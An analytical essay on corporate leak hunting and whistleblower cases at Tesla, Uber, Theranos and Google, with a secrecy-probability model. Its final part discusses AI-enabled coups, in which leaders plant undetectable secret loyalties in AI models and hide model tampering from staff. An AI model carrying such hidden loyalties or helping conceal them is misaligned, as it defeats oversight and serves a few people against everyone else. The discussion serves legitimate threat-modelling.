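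In 2021 he discovered that he could open far more files than a technician needed. The Oman Observer's *Man vs. Musk* (2023) reports that he says he found sensitive data by typing search terms into an internal website. The files included Musk's personal data and thousands of customers' complaints about cars that accelerated or braked unexpectedly. AIWI says they also included invoices for surveillance technology and investigators targeting employees whom Tesla considered "insider threats". If so, Tesla was paying to monitor its staff while almost any of them could find its confidential files with a search.

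Krupski reported to the SEC and the US road safety regulator in November 2021, and Tesla dismissed him the next month. He then gave more than 100 gigabytes of data to Handelsblatt, which began publishing the Tesla Files in May 2023. The files contained personal data on more than 75,000 people, along with about 2,400 complaints of sudden acceleration and 1,500 of unexpected braking. A complaint does not prove the car was at fault, since drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, but a regulator would want to know about thousands of them.

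Tesla called Krupski a "disgruntled former employee", according to Carscoops. The company obtained an injunction that stopped him sharing the data, and on 1 June 2023 police searched his home and seized nearly all his electronic devices. He says Tesla had secured the order without his knowledge.

A Norwegian district court lifted the injunction in July 2024. It held that Krupski was a legitimate whistleblower who had tried to raise his concerns internally, and that Tesla's lack of openness had made it necessary to go outside the company, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024). The judges relied on Norwegian employment law and the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. Krupski's lawyer said the ruling applied even though the data belonged to Tesla and Krupski had not been authorised to access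 it.

Tripp and Krupski both complained internally, then gave a journalist internal Tesla data that they thought exposed a danger. The Nevada judge asked whether Tripp had permission to use the data as he did, whereas the Norwegian court asked whether the public needed to know and whether Krupski had tried other routes first. Tripp might have done better in Norway, although his claims were less well documented, and Krupski would probably have had a much harder time in Nevada.

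In December 2024 the district court ruled that Tesla had retaliated against Krupski unlawfully. It awarded him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000) and ordered Tesla to pay nearly 2 million kroner towards his legal costs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla*. Blueprint, which supports Krupski and had given him a prize, acknowledges that the damages fell well short of what his lawyers wanted. Carscoops reports that he had asked for €250,000 in total, about twenty times what he received.

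In late 2025 an appeal court confirmed that Tesla must pay Krupski's costs over the injunction and ordered the company to delete the information gathered in the search. The Supreme Court refused Tesla's further appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Krupski's fundraising page, *Support Truth and Justice*. He writes there that Tesla "has now lost at every level", but his main compensation case was still due before the appeal court that April. Its outcome does not seem to be public.

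### Did protection come in time?

Legal outcomes mostly came too late to save anyone's job. The table shows the time from the company's action (or from the charge, in the case about Apple's rules) to the first ruling, settlement or withdrawal that resolved the claim or sent it back.

| Case | Start | First outcome | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and Costa, dismissal | April 2020 | September 2021 | 17 months | Lost wages and a notice to staff |
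| Gjøvik, Apple's rules | October 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 6 months | Apple rewrote the rules |
| Gjøvik, dismissal | September 2021 | September 2025 | 4 years | Labour board dropped the claim; her own lawsuit is separate |
| Krupski, injunction | May 2023 | July 2024 | 14 months | Court lifted it |
| Krupski, retaliation | December 2021 | December 2024 | 3 years | 150,000 kroner and legal costs |
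| Baig, dismissal | February 2025 | March 2026 | 13 months | Court dismissed the suit, but he can refile |

A person without a salary can't easily wait three years. Krupski's damages work out at about 4,200 kroner for each month between his dismissal and the ruling:

150,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 4,200

That is roughly £280 a month. Krupski says he is unemployed and deeply in debt. He is asking for donations, so he has a reason to stress his hardship, but the figures make it easy to believe.

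The delays also weaken the law's effect on companies. Tesla had to pay about 13 times as much for Krupski's lawyers as to Krupski himself, but the total was still trivial for a company of its size. Meanwhile, Tesla's injunction had kept him from sharing the files for more than a year. It did little to stop the story because Handelsblatt already had a copy, but it might have worked if Tesla had found him sooner.

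Press coverage worked faster than any of these proceedings. Amazon said it had stopped monitoring the drivers' groups as soon as Vice asked about them, and publicity gave Haugen much of her protection. Yet US law protects giving documents to the press less than any other kind of disclosure. An employee who goes to a reporter may get a quick result but also be sued, and the legally preferred route may take years to produce an answer.

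### Do the rules separate whistleblowing from product leaks?

Apple's 2025 settlement removed pay and working conditions from the company's definition of confidential information, which is a real but partial improvement.

There is less evidence from the other companies, and it is less encouraging. Amazon's communications policy, as NECN described it in 2021, depended on whether a manager had approved the remark, not on its subject. Meta's rules, as its spokesperson described them in 2025, forbid leaking "no matter the intent". Tesla appears to have classed conduct like Krupski's as "insider threats", a category that also includes spying.

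Even Apple's exceptions depend on the subject of a disclosure rather than on how much the public needs to know it. Apple's rules allow an engineer to tell a reporter what she earns, or that fumes in the laboratory are making her and her colleagues ill. But if she tells the reporter that an unreleased phone can catch fire, she has disclosed a product secret. She could report the danger to a regulator, but the regulator might not act before the phone goes on sale.

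## Have leak investigations kept real misconduct hidden?

The disputes at Apple, Amazon, Meta and Tesla are poor tests of whether leak hunting can hide wrongdoing, because in most of them nobody has established serious wrongdoing. Uber and Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, are better tests, since juries convicted Uber's security chief and both of Theranos's leaders. Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, is useful for comparison, but it was contested rather than unlawful, because China required the censorship and no court found that Google broke the law by working on it.

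The same five questions apply to each secret: what the company hid, how many people knew, how long it lasted, how much secrecy rules or investigators helped keep it hidden, and how it came out.

### Uber's Greyball

Uber used software called Greyball to show chosen users a false version of its app. When Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission, inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Uber had tagged the inspectors' accounts, so the inspectors saw cars that did not exist, or drivers cancelled on them. The New York Times revealed the tool in March 2017 and reported that staff identified officials by looking for people who often opened the app near government offices, and for payment cards linked to police credit unions.

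At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, according to the Times, and the company's lawyers had approved it. Some of those 50 doubted that it was legal or ethical, yet it stayed out of the press for more than two years. There is no public evidence that Uber's investigators threatened anyone to keep it quiet, and they may not have needed to. Uber said the tool also protected drivers from violent customers and from competitors, so many who knew about it could have considered it an ordinary defence against fraud.

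Four current and former employees described Greyball to the Times soon after a former engineer's account of sexual harassment had drawn public attention to Uber. Within days, the company banned its use against regulators. Greyball had deceived officials, and the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, but it is not known to have charged anyone over the program.

### Uber's 2016 data breach

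Joseph Sullivan was head of security at Facebook before he took the same job at Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber over an earlier theft of data, and on 4 November 2016 Sullivan testified to it about the company's security. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that Uber had been breached again. They had taken records on about 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and they wanted money.

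Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and that the story outside the security group was to be that "this investigation does not exist", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. They used pseudonyms, so Sullivan's team tracked them down and made them sign again in their real names. Sullivan's lawyer claimed that an electronic fingerprint from the signing software helped to find them, Courthouse News reports.

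This is the clearest case here of investigators helping to hide a crime. They found the two outsiders most able to expose the breach and bound them to silence, although they were not pursuing a leaker.

Sullivan's lawyer told the jury that at least 30 other employees had known, including people in the legal and communications departments, and asked, "Is this what concealment looks like?" This could still be concealment, because the people dealing with the FTC did not know. Sabrina Ross, a privacy lawyer who had worked on Uber's settlement with the agency, testified that Sullivan kept it from her, Courthouse News reports. Salle Yoo, the general counsel, said that Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, had not told her either, which Courthouse News says was not unusual for him. Kalanick knew that the hackers had signed.

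Sullivan was also Uber's deputy general counsel, and one of the lawyers who worked for him knew about the breach. Having lawyers close to the investigation did not stop the abuse at Uber or at Hewlett-Packard.

The secret lasted about a year, and it did not end with a leak. Kalanick resigned in June 2017, and that autumn his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked Sullivan about the incident. Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing, according to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Outside lawyers examining the security team for Uber's board found out about the breach, Bloomberg reported at the time, and in November Khosrowshahi dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public. The secret might well have lasted longer if Kalanick had kept his job, because there is no sign that any of the 30 was about to talk.

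Sullivan argued in his defence that companies routinely keep such inquiries confidential, that telling the FTC was the legal department's responsibility, and that Khosrowshahi blamed him to protect his own reputation. The jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*). The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and ruled that a non-disclosure agreement could not retroactively make the hackers' break-in lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

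The year of secrecy did harm. Uber reached a preliminary settlement with the FTC while the agency did not know about the second breach, and the hackers went on to break into another company, Lynda.com.

### Richard Jacobs's allegations

Richard Jacobs was Uber's manager of global intelligence until the company demoted him in February 2017. That April his superior, Mat Henley, heard that Jacobs was sending confidential documents to his personal email and decided to dismiss him. Jacobs resigned first, in an email to Kalanick and other executives that accused his colleagues of crimes. His lawyer followed with a 37-page letter on 5 May, which a judge later published in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

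Several of the allegations concerned secrecy. Jacobs said the team used self-deleting messages and computers that nobody could trace to Uber, and that an Uber lawyer taught staff to mark documents as legally privileged when they were not seeking legal advice. He also said investigators had identified an employee from a secretly recorded call about sexual harassment, and that the employee later left.

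Jacobs has since withdrawn much of this. Four former colleagues sued him for libel, and when he settled in 2021 he apologised and wrote that he had never meant to suggest they broke the law. According to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, his claims about wiretapping employees, hacking foreign governments and stealing trade secrets were untrue. The recorded call seems to be part of the wiretapping claim, so it should not count as evidence that Uber hunted employees this way.

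In 2017, well before the settlement, Jacobs had also backed away under oath from his claim to know that Uber had used covert methods to steal secrets from Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, according to Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017).

Other parts of his account have support. Nicholas Gicinto, one of the colleagues he accused, who later became an investigator at Tesla, told the Times that a contractor had recorded people in a hotel lobby who were travelling with the head of Didi, a Chinese rival. Khosrowshahi acknowledged in November 2017 that staff had often used disappearing messages and said he had stopped the practice.

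Uber kept the letter private for more than six months. It hired a law firm to investigate and paid Jacobs and his lawyer $7.5 million for their cooperation. Jacobs received $4.5 million of that, according to Fortune (2017), and the deal barred him from disparaging the company. The law firm's findings never became public, though the accused men say the firm cleared them. Meanwhile, Uber gave members of the team new work that included looking for employees who leaked to the media.

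Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets at the time, but Angela Padilla, the Uber lawyer who received the letter, did not give it to the lawyers defending that case. Fortune (2017) reports that she took "full responsibility" for this and denied any cover-up. Uber's payment to Jacobs may have kept him from going to the press, but the letter emerged in November because federal prosecutors told the judge about it. A court-appointed official concluded that Uber should have disclosed the letter.

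### Theranos

Theranos said it could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, ran the company with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, and it began offering tests to the public in 2013. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, said about a third of the results from the company's devices were potentially wrong and that patients were using them to make medical decisions, according to Good Morning America. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified that he left in November 2014 because he had no faith in the results. Holmes's lawyers questioned his competence, Fortune (2021) reports. But Holmes acknowledged at her trial that Cheung's concerns had proved correct, according to Dark Daily.

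It is unclear how many employees knew. The people running the tests could see the problem. One of them, Tyler Shultz, complained to Holmes and warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the board. In 2014 he also sent an anonymous complaint to the New York officials who ran a quality-testing programme (Longreads, 2016). Theranos went on testing patients for more than a year. Hiding the facts from the board is not always necessary, because a director who hears an allegation may believe the chief executive instead.

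The legal pressure became severe in 2015, when John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal was investigating Theranos. The company accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and sent lawyers to press him to name other sources, according to KQED. He recalled in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* that his parents told him to sign whatever the company wanted. He refused. He told the Journal that the dispute cost his family more than $400,000 in legal fees.

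BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that after Cheung had moved to another job, a man waited in a car all day to hand her a letter from David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators. The letter accused her of disclosing trade secrets and came to an address few people knew.

Shultz says private investigators followed him too. His claim is believable because Theranos's records show that it paid investigators $150,000 for a project named after him and Cheung, according to My Central Oregon's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. Holmes testified that the company threatened Cheung only to protect its trade secrets. Some of the information may have been secret, but that does not explain why Theranos wanted the names of other people who had complained about faulty tests.

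Theranos's leak hunt succeeded in identifying two of Carreyrou's most important sources before he published anything, but it failed to protect the secret. Cheung complained to federal regulators in September 2015, about three months after she received the letter, and the Journal published its first article in October. Business Insider reports that Holmes had also met Rupert Murdoch, a Theranos investor whose company owned the Journal, in the hope that he would intervene, but he never did.

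The regulators then banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, and Theranos had to withdraw or correct tens of thousands of test results. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, though Holmes's jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. The Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

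Theranos threatened Shultz and Cheung too late to silence them, because both had left with what they knew and at least one had already spoken to the reporter. An earlier threat might have worked better. Both were also unusually stubborn, and there is no record of how many of their colleagues received a similar warning and said nothing.

### Google's Dragonfly

Google began work in the spring of 2017 on Dragonfly, a search app that would have hidden websites and search terms that the Chinese government bans, including material on human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed the project on 1 August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. The Intercept's source objected to the project on ethical grounds.

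Google kept Dragonfly secret mainly by limiting who knew about it. According to The Intercept, managers told some staff on the project that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues who weren't, and senior leaders often avoided taking notes. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the project's privacy review, said its leaders shut members of the security and privacy teams out of important meetings. Google described Dragonfly as exploratory and said it was not close to launching a search product in China.

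The Intercept also quoted an employee who said the leadership's biggest fear was opposition from Google's own staff. If that is right, Google hid a decision from employees who would object, using the same method Apple uses to hide a phone from competitors.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest within weeks of the leak. When chief executive Sundar Pichai answered questions about China at a staff meeting that August, someone relayed his remarks to a New York Times reporter, who posted them online while he was still speaking. In September a Google engineer circulated a memo saying that the app would require people to log in and would track their location. Human resources told staff to delete their copies, and it put trackers in its emails to see who had read the order. The Intercept reported the memo's contents anyway.

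That December, The Intercept reported that Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches from a Google-owned Chinese website to decide what to censor. Google's privacy staff had learned of this from the press. After they complained, the engineers lost access to the data and the work more or less stopped. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

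The leak was probably necessary for this outcome, because the privacy staff and the protesters learned from it what was going on. It may not have been enough on its own, since members of Congress and the US vice president had also attacked Dragonfly, and China might never have allowed Google to launch it.

### How the secrets compare

| Secret | What the company hid | Who knew | How long it lasted | What secrecy rules or investigators contributed | How it came out |
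|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyball | A false app shown to officials | At least 50 staff | More than 2 years | No known threats | Current and former staff told the press |
| Uber's 2016 breach | Theft of 57 million users' data | More than 30 staff, according to the defence | About 1 year | Tight compartmenting; investigators found the hackers and bound them to silence | New management investigated |
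| Jacobs's letter | Allegations of spying and evading legal disclosure, many later withdrawn | Unknown | More than 6 months | A settlement and a ban on disparagement | Prosecutors told a judge |
| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Unknown; laboratory staff, and one director who heard the allegation | About 2 years | Legal threats and private investigators | Former staff told the press and regulators |
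| Dragonfly | A censored search engine | A few hundred staff | About 16 months | Compartmenting and threats of dismissal | A source told the press |

None of these secrets lasted, but a delay can be all that a company needs. Portland let Uber operate legally from April 2015, almost two years before anyone outside the company knew about Greyball, so Uber no longer needed the tool there when the story appeared.

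Restricting who had access to information seems to have contributed more to these delays than pressuring leakers did. Theranos applied by far the most pressure, which delayed its exposure by a few months at most. Uber's breach stayed secret for a year without any known threat against an employee.

A rough calculation suggests that this silence needs no special explanation. Suppose 300 people knew about Dragonfly for 16 months before one of them leaked it. That is one leak in 4,800 person-months. If Uber's staff were equally likely to talk, the chance that 30 people would all stay silent for 12 months is:

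(1 − 1/4,800)³⁶⁰ ≈ 93 per cent

Google had threatened its staff, which may have lowered that rate. No threats are known in the Greyball case, where there was one leak in about 1,350 person-months (50 people for 27 months). At that rate, a group of 30 would still have about a 77 per cent chance of keeping a secret for a year. People differ far more than this calculation assumes, and each rate comes from a single leak. But a group of that size could easily stay silent for a year without any leak hunters.

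### Why exposed cases mislead

These secrets are known only because they came out, which makes secrecy look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 companies are hiding serious misconduct and half of them employ leak hunters. Ten of the 50 with leak hunters are exposed, as are 30 of the 50 without. Leak hunting would then have cut the risk of exposure from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. But anyone who studied only the 40 exposed companies would find that leak hunting had failed at all ten that used it.

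The durations are biased in the same way, because the table cannot include a secret that a company has kept for ten years and is still keeping. For more than six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. The exposure began with researchers, not a leaker, when they measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

Uber was also in unusual trouble in 2017. Its new chief executive had good reason to examine his predecessor's decisions, a rival was suing the company, and it had drawn prosecutors' attention. A company with the same secrets but a secure leader and no lawsuits might have kept them hidden much longer.

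## What would a leader with a covert project gain from these teams and tools?

A chief executive with a secure job and no lawsuits might keep a covert project hidden longer than Uber or Theranos did. Some researchers worry about what the head of an AI company could do from that position. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

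People who seize power have always needed a lot of help. A general who overthrows a government needs soldiers to follow his orders, and a president who defies the courts needs officials to go along with it. Any of these people can refuse or warn someone. Davidson and his colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace many of these helpers, letting a small group, or even one person, take power with little human cooperation. A leader might openly make AI systems loyal to himself, or have engineers build in a secret loyalty that other users can't detect. He might also keep the most capable systems to himself and use them for hacking, weapons design or strategy.

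The head of an AI company has an advantage because the company can use each new system before outsiders know what it can do. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on how attackers could sabotage or subvert AI models, singles out executives for "particular scrutiny". It warns that a sudden jump in capabilities could expose them to "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own systems. But it also ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out, so a plan that needs few helpers could still fail for technical reasons.

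This section describes what could happen, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used leak hunters to hide such a plan. But a leader who tried would already have a security department, contracts and a discreet workforce, all of which the company had put in place for ordinary reasons.

### Secrecy that nobody finds odd

At a company that hides every new product, a covert project would look like any other, and its locked doors would not make anyone suspicious. Apple's staff are used to frosted windows and badges that stop working, and Google hid Dragonfly from its own employees with much the same methods.

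AI companies have an even better reason for secrecy than phone makers, since a thief who copies a model gets most of what the company spent on training it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which proposes what these companies should report about the models they use themselves, notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders. A security officer therefore has a strong case for giving fewer people access to training, but this would also leave fewer people able to notice that someone had tampered with a model.

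A leader could pass off a locked room as ordinary product secrecy more easily than a lack of results, because a secret phone eventually goes on sale. A project that used a great deal of computing power for a year and produced nothing would probably puzzle the finance staff and the engineers competing for the same machines.

Employees in compartmented companies also learn not to ask questions. This could help hide a covert project more than the locked doors do, because each piece of evidence may look harmless on its own. Suppose one engineer knows that someone retrained a model over a weekend, and another knows that a manager cancelled the safety tests due that Monday. If they never discuss their work, they won't connect the two facts. Google's own privacy staff learned part of what Dragonfly was doing from the press.

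But employees who don't ask about a locked room usually assume it contains a product. Google's staff were discreet because they trusted the company. They lost that trust when they learned what Dragonfly was, and they stopped being discreet.

### Records and the people who search them

A leader could look for leakers without new monitoring, because companies already keep access logs, emails and chat messages. Meta also recorded its employees' keystrokes for a time to train AI. AI has made such records faster to search. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text of a news article to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The Decoder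 is relaying a report by The Information, which cited one person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

A tool like this would speed up the search, but it could still return a long list of innocent people, and it couldn't detect a conversation in a car park.

The records also endanger the leader, because they show who retrained the model and who cancelled the tests. Deleting them can leave an obvious gap or be an offence in itself.

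It would also help the leader if investigators answered to them, as Tesla's did to Elon Musk. Nobody independent then has to ask whether the company should have kept the leaked information secret. In principle, the term "insider threat" covers executives, and *AI Integrity* uses it that way, but a security team is badly placed to investigate someone who can dismiss it.

Investigators may still refuse to take part in a crime. Joseph Sullivan's conviction over the Uber breach showed that security chiefs can be convicted for helping to hide a crime, even if the chief executive knows about it, and a general counsel can lose her licence. These risks don't guarantee honesty, as Hewlett-Packard's lawyers showed, but a leader could not count on the whole department to go along.

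### A story about the leaker, and the money to pursue it

If someone did talk, the company could describe that person as a thief or a saboteur, as Musk did with Martin Tripp. The security trade's categories make this easy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* discusses "personal grievances and misguided ideological motivations" together with espionage and sabotage for foreign adversaries. The paper is about people who might steal, misuse or alter a dangerous model, and it does not call whistleblowers saboteurs. But copying files to prove wrongdoing leaves much the same trail as copying them to sell.

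OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a case. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. OpenAI may well have been right. A small outside organisation could be an easy target for hackers, and details of an AI system's weaknesses can be dangerous. But OpenAI's explanation concerns how the researchers handled the information, and would fit equally well whether the information was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

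The label can also affect whether people believe a disclosure. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out that confessions and leaks often fail to establish a secret as fact, because the public has trouble telling true ones from false ones. He adds that a secret may survive on "plausible deniability" even after some people know it. A story about a bitter or disloyal employee would make the denial more plausible. The story is less effective when the leak includes documents, and a court may eventually test it, though Tripp's case shows how long that can take.

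Legal costs also favour the leader, because he spends the company's money while the employee spends her own. Tyler Shultz's family had to spend its own money when Theranos threatened him. Whistleblower law may not protect the employee either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that an action, such as releasing a model without the promised checks, can clearly pose a risk and break a company's own safety policy without breaking any law. It also raised the question of whether protection should extend to contractors. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has protected some safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, but it does not cover giving documents to a reporter.

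A lawsuit would be awkward for someone hiding a serious crime, because the company would have to tell a judge what the secret was, and the defendant's lawyers could ask for its emails. A threatening letter is less risky for the company, but it works only if it frightens the recipient.

### Why a leak hunt could backfire

An investigator who hunts a leaker can later become a witness, as Sean Gouthro did after he fell out with Tesla. An investigator who looked into a leak from a covert project would be a more dangerous witness, because it's hard to search for the source of a leak without knowing roughly what leaked. The leader could give the investigators a false explanation, but some would probably see through it, because their job is to notice inconsistencies.

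Inquiries also produce emails, interview notes and invoices that can become public later, as some of Hewlett-Packard's and Theranos's records did. Involving lawyers may protect some of this material, but US courts do not extend legal privilege to communications that further a crime or fraud.

The hunt may draw more attention than the leak, as it did in Tripp's case. An employee who hears that investigators are questioning colleagues about a secret project learns that it exists and that somebody considers it worth exposing.

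People moved by conscience may accept the penalty anyway. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI's crime laboratory wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bogus forensic science. They ignored him, and he exposed the problem publicly in 1998. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave up his career and his home in 2013 to reveal its mass surveillance, so threats of dismissal would hardly have stopped him.

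However, people can take a long time to act on their conscience. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials observed African-American men with syphilis and denied them penicillin after it had become the standard cure. The study continued for about 25 more years before Peter Buxtun, a public health official whose managers had dismissed his concerns, took the story to the press.

Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, notes that Whitehurst, Snowden and Buxtun had not taken part in what they exposed but worked close enough to find out about it. Participants in a covert project have their own reasons to keep quiet, including money, reputation and the risk of prison, whether or not anyone is hunting leakers. Compartments and threats would therefore do more to restrain the people who work nearby, whom the leader did not choose for their loyalty.

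Employees who loyally keep a product launch secret also wouldn't necessarily do the same for a crime. Apple's employees keep a phone secret partly because they want it to surprise customers, and few would feel that way about a coup. But Uber's staff kept Greyball out of the press for more than two years, perhaps because they could see it as a defence against fraud. A covert project with an equally respectable explanation might keep people's loyalty for some time.

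### How many people can keep a secret?

David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, devised a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The version for a group of constant size, in Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance that someone has exposed the secret after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. (In the earlier formula for a would-be leaker's decision, p and L meant the chance and the cost of getting caught.)

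One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N people do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average rate of exposure per year, and the exponential converts it into the chance of exposure within t years.

Suppose p is 0.000004, or four in a million, and the leader needs five years. For 50 people:

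1 − exp(−5 × (1 − 0.999996^50)) ≈ 0.1 per cent

For 5,000 people:

1 − exp(−5 × (1 − 0.999996^5,000)) ≈ 9 per cent

When the result is small, it's close to p × N × t. For the larger group that gives 0.000004 × 5,000 × 5, or 10 per cent. Halving p therefore has about the same effect as halving N. A leak hunt that made all 5,000 people half as willing to speak would cut the risk to about 5 per cent, which is as useful to this leader as doing without half the staff. The evidence on deterrence is too weak to show that any company has managed that.

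An inquiry could also raise the risk of a leak, because more people learn the secret. Suppose 20 people know about a project, and a hunt for a leaker brings in five investigators, two lawyers and a human resources manager, all of whom learn about it. In the calculation, N rises from 20 to 28, so the hunt has to reduce everyone's willingness to speak by about 29 per cent just to return the risk to where it started.

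### What is wrong with the formula

Grimes published a correction in March 2016. His original equations were wrong when the number of people changed over time, for example through deaths. His graphs showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, though a running total can't fall. Robbins (2017) wrote in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" The corrected formula adds up the rate of exposure over the whole period. Both versions give the same result for a group of constant size, so the example above is still correct (Grimes (2016), in *Correction*).

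The formula also oddly limits the rate of exposure to one a year, however many people know, though this hardly affects small groups. Even with a million people who can't keep a secret, the chance of exposure is only 63 per cent in the first year and takes three years to reach 95 per cent. That's why Grimes found such similar lifetimes for a fake moon landing involving 411,000 people (3.7 years) and a suppressed cancer cure involving 714,000 (3.2 years).

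The value of p is a much bigger problem. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study and the FBI laboratory scandal. He assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives a p of about 0.000004. He used that figure because it was the lowest of the three.

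Hagen objects that all three are exposed secrets, which would make p too high. Grimes acknowledged the possibility but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. One was to count every NSA employee, although very few can have known about PRISM. Robbins suggested the number could have been in the hundreds, or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation makes p a hundred times higher.

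The two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Grimes reasonably chose a low p, because he wanted to show that huge conspiracies would fail even if their members were remarkably discreet. But that makes his figure a poor guide to how safe a small conspiracy would be, because using it means assuming the discretion that the leader would need.

The table applies Grimes's formula over five years, using his lowest and highest estimates and rough rates for Dragonfly (one leak among 300 people in 16 months) and Greyball (one among 50 people in 27 months).

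| Basis for p | Yearly chance per person | 5 people | 50 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.000004 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| FBI laboratory | 0.000245 | 0.6% | 6% | 97% |
| Dragonfly | 0.0025 | 6% | 44% | 99% |
| Greyball | 0.0089 | 20% | 83% | 99% |

For 50 people, the formula gives answers from 0.1 to 83 per cent, so neither a regulator nor the leader can use it to predict whether such a group would keep its secret. The Dragonfly and Greyball rates probably fit a technology company better than the PRISM rate does, because they are based on the number of people who were said to know, but each comes from a single exposed secret.

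Grimes's formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, that each person acts independently, and that the likelihood stays constant over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) calls this last assumption "memoryless". But people respond to what others do and what happens to them, so a resignation may encourage someone else to speak, and a prosecution may silence many people. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the researchers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust fumes.

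### If AI does the work of the staff

In every row of the table, the risk falls steeply as fewer people know, which is the main reason to think AI could make covert projects easier. Apple told some 5,000 people about its car project because it needed many of them to build the car. If AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and check the results, a leader might need 50 people, or five. At Dragonfly's rate, the chance of exposure over five years would fall from 99 per cent to 44 per cent with 50 people and 6 per cent with five.

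Even before AI, "someone would have talked" was a weak argument against the existence of a small conspiracy. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross uses Grimes's lowest value for p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret. He calculates that a secret known to 100 people would have only about a 4 per cent chance of coming out in a century, and that the chance would take about 7,327 years to reach 95 per cent. Nobody should take that number literally, but Ross is right that the formula gives no grounds for dismissing a small conspiracy.

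The value of leak hunting depends partly on how many people work on a project. Suppose again that a company's threats make everyone half as willing to speak, starting from Dragonfly's rate. With 5,000 people, the risk of a leak stays at about 99 per cent. With 50 it falls from 44 to 26 per cent, and with five it falls from 6 to 3 per cent. On these numbers, leak hunting reduces the risk most for a medium-sized project and hardly at all for a very large one. AI that cut a project from thousands of people to dozens would therefore make leak hunting much more useful to a leader, though a leader whose project was cut to a handful of people would hardly need it.

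The formula also leaves out some differences between small and large groups. A leader can choose five people for their loyalty much more easily than 5,000, and each of the five would know that they would be suspected immediately if something leaked. But each would also understand the whole plan, so they couldn't tell themselves that they didn't know what their work was for, as an engineer who writes one component among thousands can.

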